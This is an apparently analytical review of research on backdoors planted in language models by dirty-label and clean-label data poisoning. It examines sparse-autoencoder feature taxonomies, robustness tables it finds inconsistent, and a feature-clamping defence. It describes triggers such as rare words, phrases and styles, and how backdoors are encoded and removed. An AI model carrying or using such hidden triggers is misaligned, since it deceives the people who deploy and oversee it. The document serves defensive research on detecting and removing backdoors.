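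Both errors could distort the comparison between dirty-label and clean-label backdoors if they affect one kind more than the other. For example, a clean-label backdoor might rely more on later layers to combine the trigger with the content of the text. The direct path would then capture less of the backdoor's mechanism, and so would the top-ranked features.

### Attribution against ablation

Attribution can predict the effect of switching off a feature well if it includes the later layers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four language models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. They switched off single features and checked whether the model's score for the answer rose or fell. Gradients, which are computed through the later layers, predicted the direction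 correctly in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. A linear fit between a feature's activation and the answer's score did so in only 17% to 35%, although this counts a prediction of zero as wrong. Many of those zeros came from features that never fire on the last token, the only token the fit used.

Zeng and colleagues' formula lies between these two methods. It is more than a correlation because it uses the model's actual output direction. But it leaves out the later layers that made the gradients accurate, so the good results for gradients do not carry over to it. Gradients also have limits, because they describe small changes. When Guo, Li and Chen pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases.

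Direct attribution also seems to select too many components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared it with patching, which replaces a component's activation and measures the effect on the output, in transformers that find formulas to fit data. Direct attribution consistently picked larger circuits, with many components that the task did not need, and gave no clear cutoff. Selecting a fixed number of top features, as Zeng and colleagues did, has the same weakness.

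Zeng and colleagues run a causal test that resets features to reference values, but they choose those features by a different rule, so the test does not check their attribution ranking. They could check the ranking by computing gradients, which takes one backward pass per prompt, and then switching off the top features one at a time in both dirty-label and clean-label models.

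## Activation profiles of the features behind each kind of backdoor

A feature can rank high in attribution because it activates only when the backdoor does, or because the model already used it and the backdoor increases its activation. To tell these cases apart, Zeng and colleagues averaged each top-ranked feature's activation in each of four conditions (clean or poisoned model, clean or triggered input) and sorted the features into four types by the pattern of the averages. This sorting is the main evidence for their claim that models encode the two kinds of backdoor differently.

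### The sorting rule

Let $\bar z^{CC}$, $\bar z^{CT}$, $\bar z^{PC}$ and $\bar z^{PT}$ be a feature's mean activations over inputs from the source class. The rule has two adjustable settings, a ratio threshold $\gamma$ and a minimum floor $\epsilon_0$. For their main results, Zeng and colleagues set them to 2 and 0.5. The rule starts by giving each feature its own floor, a tenth of its average activation or $\epsilon_0$, whichever is larger:

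$$\epsilon = \max\left(0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\bar z^{CC} + \bar z^{CT} + \bar z^{PC} + \bar z^{PT}\right),\ \epsilon_0\right)$$

Without a floor, a feature that went from 0.001 to 0.01 would count as a tenfold rise. Three tests follow in a fixed order, and the first one a feature passes determines its type.

1. It is an interaction feature if $\bar z^{PT} > \gamma\left(\max(\bar z^{CC}, \bar z^{CT}, \bar z^{PC}) + \epsilon\right)$.
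2. It is a weight-modified feature if $\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar z^{PC} + \bar z^{PT}) > \gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar z^{CC} + \bar z^{CT}) + \epsilon\right)$ and both $\bar z^{PC}$ and $\bar z^{PT}$ exceed $\epsilon$.
3. It is a suppressed feature if $\tfrac{1}{3}(\bar z^{CC} + \bar z^{CT} + \bar z^{PC}) > \gamma(\bar z^{PT} + \epsilon)$ and $\bar z^{PT} < \epsilon$.

Any feature that fails all three tests is classed as mixed. Zeng and colleagues give one example of each type, all from Gemma on the AG News topics.

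| Feature | CC | CT | PC | PT | Floor $\epsilon$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.50 | interaction |
| f837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.62 | weight-modified |
| f22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 1.09 | suppressed |
| f70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.38 | mixed |

Feature f117312 passes the first test because its activation of 14.1 exceeds the threshold of 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.0. Feature f837 fails that test because its activation of 9.8 is below 2 × (9.5 + 0.62) = 20.2. It passes the second because its average activation in the poisoned model, 9.65, exceeds 2 × (2.8 + 0.62) = 6.8. Feature f22694 is inactive when the backdoor fires, and its average activation of 14.5 in the other three conditions exceeds the threshold of 2.2.

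Feature f70759 fails the first test because its activation reaches only 52.9, below the required 2 × (28.7 + 3.38) = 64.2. It also fails the second test, because its average in the poisoned model is 40.8 and the test requires 60.5. It is far too active to count as suppressed, so it is mixed.

### What a type implies

The mixed feature, f70759, responds to the backdoor more strongly in absolute terms than the interaction feature, f117312. Its activation under PT is 24.2 above its next-highest value, compared with a gain of 13.6 for f117312. This difference doesn't affect their classification because the rule uses ratios. A feature with no activity in the other three conditions only has to exceed 1.0 to be an interaction feature, while one with a steady baseline of 28 has to gain about 35. If the ratio threshold were 1.5 instead of 2, the cutoff for f70759 would be 48.1 and it would be an interaction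 feature. Its type changes at a threshold of about 1.65.

According to Zeng and colleagues, mixed features take part in both normal and backdoor-related computation. That is a fair description of f70759, which is active on ordinary news items. But it would be wrong to infer that the trigger and the poisoned weights act together only through interaction features. The formula for the interaction in the logit margin also works for activations:

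$$\bar z^{PT} - \bar z^{PC} - \bar z^{CT} + \bar z^{CC}$$

For f70759 the interaction is 25.7 and the total change from CC to PT is 25.3, so essentially all of the change is interaction. The same is true of f117312 (13.8 and 13.6). The interaction is about 79% of the change for the suppressed feature and is negligible only for the weight-modified feature, at 4%. An "interaction feature" therefore has a large interaction and is also nearly inactive otherwise. When the mix of feature types differs between two backdoors, the difference may be in how active the features were beforehand.

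An interaction feature may also be used in normal processing, although Zeng and colleagues assume it is isolated from it. They average activations over source-class inputs only, so a sports feature that merely reflects the backdoored answer on business stories would count as an interaction feature, even though the model uses it on every ordinary sports story. Averages over clean target-class inputs would reveal such cases, but the published profiles do not include these averages.

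The mixed type has a different problem, because it includes every feature that fails all three tests. A feature that detects the trigger word equally well in the clean and the poisoned model might have activations of 0, 10, 0 and 10. It would be classed as mixed even though it doesn't mix normal and backdoor computation. A feature that drops from 10 in the first three conditions to 3 under PT is also mixed, because 3 is above its floor. A count of mixed features is therefore only a count of features that failed the tests, which can happen for several reasons. One is that a weaker backdoor raises the same features by less.

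### The count over 54 backdoors

Zeng and colleagues sorted the top features from all 54 of their backdoors by type. The table shows the percentage of features of each type, separately for the 1,610 from dirty-label backdoors and the 1,624 from clean-label ones.

| Type | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 47.0 | 20.8 |
| Suppressed | 25.5 | 20.9 |
| Mixed | 19.3 | 45.9 |
| Weight-modified | 8.3 | 12.3 |

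They conclude from this that the failure of unified defences is "structural rather than methodological". They take the counts to show that dirty-label backdoors are isolated and clean-label ones are entangled with normal processing, and infer that any single fixed assumption is unlikely to cover both.

The best argument for this conclusion is that the result is so consistent. Interaction features are the most common type in all 27 dirty-label backdoors, and mixed features are the most common in all 27 clean-label ones. The ranges also don't overlap. Out of about 60 features, the dirty-label backdoors have 22 to 35 interaction features, while the clean-label ones have 1 to 19. For mixed features, the range is 4 to 17 in dirty-label backdoors and 23 to 38 in clean-label ones.

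The sparse autoencoders for the three models also differ in design. Gemma's uses JumpReLU, which sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Llama's uses TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Qwen's uses BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number kept per token across a batch. A quirk of one design could not produce the same reversal in all three models.

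The number of interaction features also depends far more on the labelling than on the form of the trigger. Dirty-label backdoors average 31 interaction features when the trigger is a rare word, 27 when it is a phrase and 26 when it is a style. The clean-label averages are 11, 13 and 13. In Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, the form of the trigger predicted a backdoor's geometry better than its labels did.

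The evidence on weight-modified features is weaker. Zeng and colleagues describe clean-label backdoors as relying on both mixed and weight-modified features, but about three quarters of the extra weight-modified features come from Gemma. Gemma has 91 in its clean-label backdoors and 40 in its dirty-label ones, while Qwen has 36 and 34. The effect of poisoned weights on features for ordinary inputs seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the labels.

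Four of the 54 sets of counts add up to 50, 59, 62 and 63 instead of 60. These errors are too small to affect the percentages much, but the robustness tests contain more serious ones.

### Thresholds that move the counts the wrong way

f70759 changes type at a slightly lower ratio, so the overall result could depend on the thresholds. Zeng and colleagues repeated the sorting with four values of $\gamma$ (1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3) and four of $\epsilon_0$ (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), or 16 combinations for each model. They conclude that the contrast is stable, because the dirty-label backdoors have a larger share of interaction features and a smaller share of mixed ones than the clean-label backdoors in every combination.

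The size of the gap between dirty-label and clean-label backdoors varies. On Gemma, the settings behind the main results give interaction shares of 49.1% for dirty-label backdoors and 18.1% for clean-label ones. This gap of 31.0 percentage points is the widest of the 16. The next widest is 20.8 points, and the narrowest is 9.8. The table gives the interaction shares, in per cent, at the main ratio threshold of 2.

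| Minimum floor $\epsilon_0$ | Gemma, dirty | Gemma, clean | Llama, dirty | Llama, clean | Qwen, dirty | Qwen, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 36.2 | 28.7 |
| 0.25 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 55.6 | 12.6 | 37.2 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 (main results) | 49.1 | 18.1 | 48.7 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 24.9 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 27.8 | 95.9 | 0.2 | 39.3 | 23.1 |

Several of these numbers are impossible under the printed rule. To be an interaction feature, a feature must satisfy

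$$\bar z^{PT} > \gamma\left(\max(\bar z^{CC}, \bar z^{CT}, \bar z^{PC}) + \epsilon\right)$$

Raising $\gamma$ or $\epsilon_0$ never lowers the right-hand side of the interaction test. That test comes first, so changes to the later tests can't move a feature into the interaction type. Attribution selects the features before they are sorted, so changing the thresholds doesn't change which features are counted. Tightening the thresholds can therefore only lower the interaction share or leave it unchanged.

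On Gemma, the dirty-label share instead rises from 38.5% to 49.1%, then falls to 37.6% as the floor increases further. Out of 540 features, about 57 would have to start counting as interaction features when the test becomes stricter, and about 62 would have to stop counting when it becomes stricter again.

Llama's figures depart further from the printed rule. Under that rule, no combination of thresholds should give a higher share of interaction features among the dirty-label features than the loosest one ($\gamma$ = 1.5 and $\epsilon_0$ = 0). The loosest thresholds give 37.8%, but the strictest give 98.7%. The clean-label share falls from 28.5% to zero, as it should, and the mixed share grows from 38.1% to 98.5%, as expected of a leftover type.

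So in Llama's dirty-label results, the features labelled "interaction" behave like the leftovers. At $\gamma$ = 1.5 and $\epsilon_0$ = 1, the dirty-label features are 94.3% interaction and 1.9% mixed, while the clean-label features are 1.3% interaction and 93.3% mixed. This pattern would appear if the two labels had been swapped in the dirty-label results. Swapping them back would make the shares follow the rule, apart from a few rises of up to 3.5 points. It would also nearly remove the contrast between the two paradigms, because their interaction shares would never differ by more than about nine points outside the main settings.

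This is a conjecture, and only the code or the raw activations could confirm it. A rule different from the printed one could also be responsible. Qwen behaves similarly, but the effect is milder. With $\epsilon_0$ at 1, its dirty-label interaction share rises from 38.9% to 55.4% as $\gamma$ goes from 1.5 to 3, and its clean-label share falls from 28.5% to 15.7%.

Llama's shares probably vary so widely because its autoencoder produces smaller activations. The floor $\epsilon_0$ is a fixed amount, so it hardly affects features with activations of 14 or 53, like those in the Gemma examples, but it can reclassify most features with activations around 1 or 2. With the strictest thresholds, even an otherwise silent feature has to exceed 3.

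The test of how many features to include has a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues varied the number and found the contrast each time. The percentages for 30 and 60 features are identical in all three models, presumably because both describe the same run, with 30 features on each side. With 20 features per side, 291 of Llama's 360 dirty-label features (80.8%) are interaction features. The main count is only 258, even though it takes 30 per side. The larger selection should contain the smaller one, so the main counts and this test must have used different features or a different rule.

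### Changing the autoencoder

Zeng and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other public autoencoders, keeping the thresholds and the number of features at their main values. The autoencoders differ in width (the total number of features) and in how many features are active on each token. The last three columns give interaction shares in per cent and the gap between them in percentage points.

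| Model | Autoencoder | Dirty | Clean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | main results | 49.1 | 18.1 | 31.0 |
| Gemma | 131,000 features, 63 active | 35.6 | 29.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemma | 131,000 features, 109 active | 38.3 | 28.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma | 16,000 features, 76 active | 34.7 | 26.9 | 7.8 |
| Gemma | 16,000 features, 142 active | 36.9 | 28.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama | main results | 48.7 | 19.4 | 29.3 |
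| Llama | 131,000 features, 128 active | 85.9 | 4.3 | 81.6 |
| Llama | 131,000 features, 256 active | 90.4 | 2.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen | main results | 43.1 | 24.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen | 131,000 features, 128 active | 37.4 | 28.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen | 131,000 features, 256 active | 44.1 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

None of the four Gemma autoencoders gives a result close to the main one, although two have the same width as the autoencoder that produced it. With the first, the feature types are almost balanced. Dirty-label backdoors have 35.6% interaction features and 28.7% mixed features, while clean-label backdoors have 29.8% interaction features and 33.5% mixed features.

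These figures may also explain the odd values in the threshold tests. On Gemma, the autoencoder with 109 active features gives a dirty-label share of 38.3%, which fits between the 38.5% and 37.6% on either side of the main value. For Llama and Qwen, the versions with 128 active features give 85.9% and 37.4%, which also fit the sequences. Zeng and colleagues most likely ran the threshold tests with these autoencoders and filled in the main settings from a separate run. If so, the tests do not check the main result, because they used a different set of features, for which the gap on Gemma is about 10 points rather than 31.

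Under the structural explanation, the mix of feature types decides whether BEEAR works. A gap of 6 to 10 points in that mix seems too small to explain the cross-test results for Gemma, where BEEAR worked well on dirty-label backdoors and did little against clean-label ones. The difference in outcome should also be larger in models where the mix differs more. But after BEEAR, the average attack success rates for the two kinds differ by nearly the same amount in all three models: 73 points in Llama, 74 in Gemma and 75 in Qwen. The main counts don't fit the explanation any better, since Qwen has the smallest gap in interaction features and the largest gap in attack success. The cross-test has errors of its own, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the explanation.

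The direction of the difference is better supported than its size. On Gemma and Qwen, dirty-label backdoors have more interaction features with every autoencoder and at every threshold, usually by 6 to 20 points. The Llama results would be the strongest evidence for the structural explanation if they were correct, but they also violate the printed rule most clearly.

### Features that another training run would not find

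Even a correct count describes the features of one particular autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the random seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They found that features depended on the seed in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders, the kind that Zeng and colleagues used for Llama, depended more on the seed than an older design did. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations rather than a list of what the model really uses.

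Variation between autoencoder seeds weakens a claim about a single feature more than it weakens a comparison of proportions. For each model, Zeng and colleagues sorted both kinds of backdoor with the same autoencoder, so a change of seed would alter both counts together. The share of mixed features could stay about the same even if f70759 had no counterpart in another autoencoder. But nobody has repeated the count across seeds, and in the Gemma results the gap nearly doubled when only the sparsity changed.

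More recently, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature how likely a similar one is to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Zeng and colleagues selected features for their large effect on the logit margin, so they may have picked mainly stable ones. But a rare trigger word is also a superficial pattern, so the features that detect the trigger are less certain to be stable than those that promote the target label.

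Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features together reflect real low-dimensional structure in the activations, which each autoencoder divides up differently. In a synthetic model with known features, autoencoders could recover the subspace that a group of features occupied without recovering the same individual features from one seed to the next.

This is a problem for any method that counts features. If one autoencoder covers a backdoor's subspace with three features and another uses twelve, the second will have more interaction features for the same backdoor. Zeng and colleagues' counts give each piece of a split feature the same weight as a whole feature. A better comparison would measure how much of the activation change from CC to PT lies in directions that clean inputs already use heavily. This measure would depend much less on how the autoencoder divides the space,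 and it would test the entanglement claim directly.

### Autoencoders applied to altered models

Public autoencoders are trained on the activations of a published model. Zeng and colleagues applied them to models they had fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Whether the features still describe the altered model has to be tested, and the evidence so far comes from models changed in other ways.

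*DLM-Scope* (2026) compared two autoencoders, one trained on the base version of Dream-7B and the other on the instruction-tuned version. Dream-7B is a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When each autoencoder's output replaced the tuned model's own activations, the effect on the model's loss was nearly identical at five of the depths tested, but not at the deepest layer. This exception is inconvenient because attribution by the direct path to the output is most accurate in the last layers.

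*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studied a rougher kind of change, deleting weights, by applying Google's public Gemma autoencoders to the pruned models. For Gemma 3 1B, the autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained. This rose to only 2.4% after half of the weights were removed by a method that takes account of how strongly each one is used. Removing the smallest half instead raised it to 7.7%, and the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. For Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained share was already 26.7% before pruning, and it rose to 53.3% after the smallest half was removed.

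Low-rank fine-tuning presumably disturbs a model less than deleting half of its weights, so the autoencoders may well still work on the poisoned models. But the loss of active features after pruning shows how a mismatch between autoencoder and model could affect the sorting. If many features became quieter because the weights had moved away from those the autoencoder learned on, their PC and PT averages would fall for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and some would count as suppressed or mixed. Using a clean fine-tuned model as the reference removes part of this effect, because its weights have also moved. The mismatch would matter if it differed between dirty-label and clean-label training. Zeng and colleagues could check this by comparing reconstruction errors and the number of active features on ordinary inputs, but they do not report these.

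### Neurons as an alternative

One way to avoid both problems is to study the neurons in the transformer's feedforward layers instead of autoencoder features. These neurons are part of the model, so there is no dictionary to train and no seed to choose. Each neuron in a clean fine-tuned model also has an obvious counterpart in a poisoned one. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in late 2026 several of them argued that this had been overstated.

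In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata drew on studies of image and language models to argue, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons can be understood directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested related claims on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They traced what causes each neuron to fire and how later parts of the network use its output, then grouped these into distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some had several important roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations.

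*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model also used in the backdoor experiments, promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, although its inputs look like a mixture of unrelated topics. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

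Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), applies this to fine-tuned models, including some with deliberately planted backdoors, by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this is true of backdoors in general, even a dirty-label backdoor may be built largely from parts that already had other uses, and the isolated interaction features could partly be a product of the autoencoder. This remains open because Shone and Dunlap did not set out to compare dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. Computing the four-condition averages for neurons in the same 54 backdoors would be enough to find out, and would be as easy as computing them for autoencoder features.

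According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that it will be hard to guarantee that an account of what a neuron does is complete, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could have a harmful role in combination with another. This concern applies especially to clean-label backdoors. If they consist of ordinary components working together, as Zeng and colleagues believe, each component could have an unremarkable profile, and a method that sorts features or neurons one at a time would miss the combination that makes the backdoor work.

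## Causal tests: resetting suspicious features

Attribution scores and activation profiles show what a feature does while a backdoor operates, but not whether the backdoor depends on it. A feature that only reflects the backdoored answer can look important on both measures. To find out which features the backdoor depends on, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

Antoun and colleagues found a single feature in the attention output of one middle layer of their language-switching model that distinguished prompts with the French trigger from ordinary text almost perfectly. But when they set this feature and the other leading candidates from the same autoencoder to zero, the share of French output rose from 97% to 100%. They therefore call a feature a detector if it picks out triggered prompts, and a causal handle only if removing it stops the behaviour or adding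 it produces it.

Zeng and colleagues ran one causal test, which they call clamping, that resets suspicious features to their values in a clean model. Clamping lowered the ASR of all 54 backdoors, both dirty-label and clean-label. This result fits poorly with their claim that unified defences fail because of the way models encode the two kinds.

### The procedure

The defender in this test has the suspect model, a small calibration set of clean inputs and a batch of inputs to protect, but does not know the trigger, the target label or the poisoning paradigm. The defender runs both sets of inputs through the model and scores each autoencoder feature $i$ by how far its average activation shifts between them:

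$$s_i = \frac{|a_i - c_i|}{\sigma_i + \eta}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's mean activation on the inputs to protect, $c_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation on the calibration set, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The $k$ features with the highest scores form the suspicious set $S$.

A reference model then supplies a new value $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ for each feature in $S$, while every other feature keeps its value $z_i^{p}$ from the poisoned model. The decoder turns the combined list $z'$ back into a residual vector. The last step adds back the part of the original vector $r^p$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct:

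$$r' = \text{Dec}(z') + \left(r^p - \text{Dec}(z^p)\right)$$

Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant offset, this simplifies to

$$r' = r^p + \sum_{i \in S}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i^{p}\right) w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Clamping therefore moves the residual vector only along the directions of the chosen features. This avoids a problem that Antoun and colleagues ran into, where the autoencoder's reconstruction could disable a backdoor before they had removed any features. The drawback is that any part of the backdoor carried by the reconstruction error passes through unchanged.

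The four example Gemma features profiled earlier show what the score can detect. In the poisoned model, the trigger raises the interaction feature by 13.7 and the mixed feature by 24.2, and lowers the suppressed feature by 13.0. All three could rank high, depending on how much they normally vary. The weight-modified feature rises by only 0.3 because the poisoned weights keep it high with or without the trigger. The score will rarely select weight-modified features, although Zeng and colleagues say that clean-label backdoors rely partly on them.

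### Low success rates for both paradigms

Zeng and colleagues tried two reference models: the pretrained base model, which a defender can download, and a clean model fine-tuned on the same task without poison. Before clamping, the average ASR for each model and paradigm was between 90% and 99%. The table shows the average ASR after clamping, as a percentage. Each average covers nine backdoors.

| Model | Paradigm | Base model as reference | Clean fine-tuned model as reference |
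|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | dirty | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma | clean | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama | dirty | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama | clean | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen | dirty | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen | clean | 4.5 | 3.1 |

With the clean fine-tuned reference, the average ASR over all three models is 3.6% for dirty-label backdoors and 3.7% for clean-label backdoors. The highest ASR for any single backdoor is 10.8% for dirty-label attacks and 15.4% for clean-label attacks. Clean accuracy is at most 0.8 points below that of a model without a backdoor.

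The base model is a weaker reference. With it, ASR still averages 5.2% for dirty-label backdoors and 7.1% for clean-label ones, and clean accuracy falls up to 4.1 points below the unpoisoned model's. The highest remaining ASR is 28.2%, for a clean-label backdoor with a style trigger in Gemma trained on LLM-LAT's safety-related requests.

The whole difference between the paradigms comes from Gemma's results on LLM-LAT, where clean-label backdoors keep an ASR of 22% to 28% and dirty-label ones keep 2% to 14%. Without those results, both types average 4.9%. Even the difference on LLM-LAT is uncertain, because the cross-test of defences appears to list the same undefended rates with the two attack types swapped. If the cross-test labels them correctly, the dirty-label backdoors are more resistant.

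The form of the trigger matters more. With the base model as reference, style triggers on LLM-LAT keep an average ASR of 19% under both paradigms, compared with 4% to 6% for everything else.

### A unified method and a structural conclusion

Zeng and colleagues conclude from their feature counts that a defense based on a single fixed assumption is unlikely to work against both dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. Clamping, however, relies on one such assumption, that a triggered input pushes some features away from their usual values and that a clean model's values for those features are safe. The scoring rule does not use the poisoned data's labels, and it works about equally well against both types of attack.

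The two can be reconciled, because dirty-label and clean-label backdoors could use different kinds of features and still both depart from what a clean model does. Clamping would lower an interaction feature from 14.1 to about 0.4 and a mixed feature from 52.9 to about 26, without anyone having to identify which is which. BEEAR and CROW each target a narrower pattern, which one kind of backdoor may lack.

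The results also fit the methodological explanation, since one method handles both dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. Any difference in encoding would then be real but would not matter to a defender who directly measures departures from clean behaviour.

But the comparison with the older defences is uneven, because clamping uses a clean reference model and its scoring rule needs a batch of inputs that contains the trigger. BEEAR and CROW use neither. Some of clamping's advantage must come from this extra information. Someone who already has a clean model fine-tuned for the task could also use it instead of the suspect one. Zeng and colleagues present clamping mainly as a way to validate their account of the features, not as a finished defence.

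I think the result is good evidence against the claim that no single assumption can cover both dirty-label and clean-label backdoors, at least for a defender with a clean reference. It is evidence about how the model encodes them only if clamping the features could have failed.

### Copying the clean model

Suppose the defender clamps every feature instead of the top $k$, and the reference model reads the same input as the suspect one. The new residual vector is then

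$$r' = \text{Dec}(z^{\text{ref}}) + \left(r^p - \text{Dec}(z^p)\right)$$

which is the clean model's reconstructed vector plus the poisoned model's reconstruction error. Apart from that error, the later layers receive what a clean model would have given them. This would remove almost any backdoor that does its work before the clamped layer, however the model encodes it. The test is informative about particular features only if $k$ is small, and Zeng and colleagues do not report $k$. Nor do they report the layer, the size of the calibration set or whether the reference model sees the trigger.

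The accuracy figures suggest that clamping copies much of the clean model. On SST-2, some backdoored models are up to 2.9 points less accurate than the clean one, but after clamping to the clean fine-tuned model, all 18 are within half a point of it. One clean-label Llama model rises from 93.1% to 96.4%, slightly above the clean model's 96.0%. Across all three datasets, this kind of clamping raises clean accuracy in 36 of 54 cases. Resetting a few features that carry only the backdoor would be unlikely to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

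The remaining ASRs are consistent with copying too. On SST-2 they average 3.6% for dirty-label backdoors and 4.2% for clean-label ones, while the clean models misclassify about 3.5% of ordinary sentences. If those errors are split evenly between the two classes, the clamped models output the attacker's label about as often as a model with no backdoor would.

Copying activations along a few directions can also transfer much of a model's behaviour. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which doesn't study backdoors, reports an experiment that replaced a base model's activations with a fine-tuned model's along the 16 directions in which they differed most. At one layer, this reached about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Even a fairly small $k$ might therefore overwrite most of what poisoned training changed, whichever types of feature were involved.

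Other defences make a whole model more like a clean one without identifying any features. *BackFlush* (2026) describes two: Fine-Mixing, which blends the weights of a clean and a suspect model and then fine-tunes the result on clean data, and model merging, which combines the parameters of several models. If clamping also works by making the model more like a clean one overall, its success against both dirty-label and clean-label backdoors is weak evidence of how either kind is encoded.

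### The choice of features and settings

To count feature types, Zeng and colleagues chose features by their contribution to the logit margin, which requires knowing the trigger and the target label. For clamping, they chose features by their shift in activation, which is more realistic for a defender. They do not report how much the two sets overlap or which types the clamped features belong to. No one has therefore tested the four types causally, and clamping could work equally well if the types were meaningless.

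A large shift in a feature's average activation also does not guarantee that the feature affects the answer. Guo, Li and Chen show that the estimated effect of removing a feature consists of a term based on its average activation and a covariance, which can have either sign. For a substantial share of the features they selected, the covariance was larger. A ranking by average shift can thus include features that have no effect on the backdoor or even counteract it.

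The inputs to protect may differ from the calibration set in other ways. If they were all negative reviews and the calibration set contained both positive and negative ones, ordinary features for disappointment would score high even though they were not part of the backdoor. Resetting those features to a clean model's values would do little harm.

Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest ASR they achieved with minimal loss of clean accuracy, so each figure is the best of several settings. Chance alone probably lowers these figures only slightly. With 1,000 test inputs and a true ASR of 5%, picking the best of ten equally good settings would lower the figure by about one percentage point. Real differences between settings are a bigger concern, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR and so can't pick the setting that minimises it.

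The best settings would themselves have been useful evidence. If dirty-label backdoors disappeared after the researchers clamped 20 features and clean-label ones only after 2,000, that would support the claim that clean-label backdoors are more spread out, while similar numbers would count against it. A curve of ASR against $k$ for each backdoor would show how many features each one required.

Antoun and colleagues also report the best results from a range of settings, but they publish the individual runs for their main comparison, which show variation that the best result alone would hide. For the French trigger, they trained four residual-stream autoencoders at the same layer. Removing features lowered the share of French output by 79 percentage points with one autoencoder and 61 with another. With the other two, reconstruction alone eliminated the French output, so they counted those tests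 as invalid.

### What accuracy reveals about entanglement

Clamping allows a rough test of whether clean-label backdoors are entangled with normal processing. If they are, removing them should reduce clean accuracy more than removing dirty-label ones. There was no sign of this. With the base model as reference, clamping lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.2 points for dirty-label backdoors and 1.0 points for clean-label ones.

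This is only weak evidence against entanglement, because clamping replaces a feature's value with one from another working model, which may serve ordinary inputs just as well. Setting the features to zero would be a harsher test. Another harsher test would be to reset only the trigger's effect on each feature to its value in the clean model, leaving the feature's response to the rest of the text unchanged. That would require matched inputs with and without the trigger.

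### Controls that would separate the explanations

Clamping $k$ random features as a control would show whether the choice of features matters. These features need to change by about as much as the suspicious ones, so they can't be picked without regard to whether they are active. If about 100 of 131,000 features are active on a given token, a random set of 100 would contain an active one less than a tenth of the time, and clamping the set would usually do nothing. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) describes a matched control, which pairs each feature under study with five random features of similar activation at the same positions in the text. Removing the random features had almost no effect.

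Resetting random features would not test whether the source of the replacement values matters. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) shows that replacing activations with clean ones cannot, by itself, separate the benefit of clean values from the benefit of disrupting the old ones. A second control could therefore reset the same suspicious features using values from unrelated inputs. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) also recommends comparing feature interventions with ordinary steering at the same layer, since a sparse method can look precise only because the method it is compared with spreads the change over every layer.

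The most direct test of the taxonomy would reset one feature type at a time. If Zeng and colleagues are right, resetting only the interaction features should remove most dirty-label backdoors and leave most clean-label ones working, while resetting only the mixed features should do more against clean-label backdoors. Both resets would have to change the same number of features by the same amount, or resetting the more common type would have an advantage.

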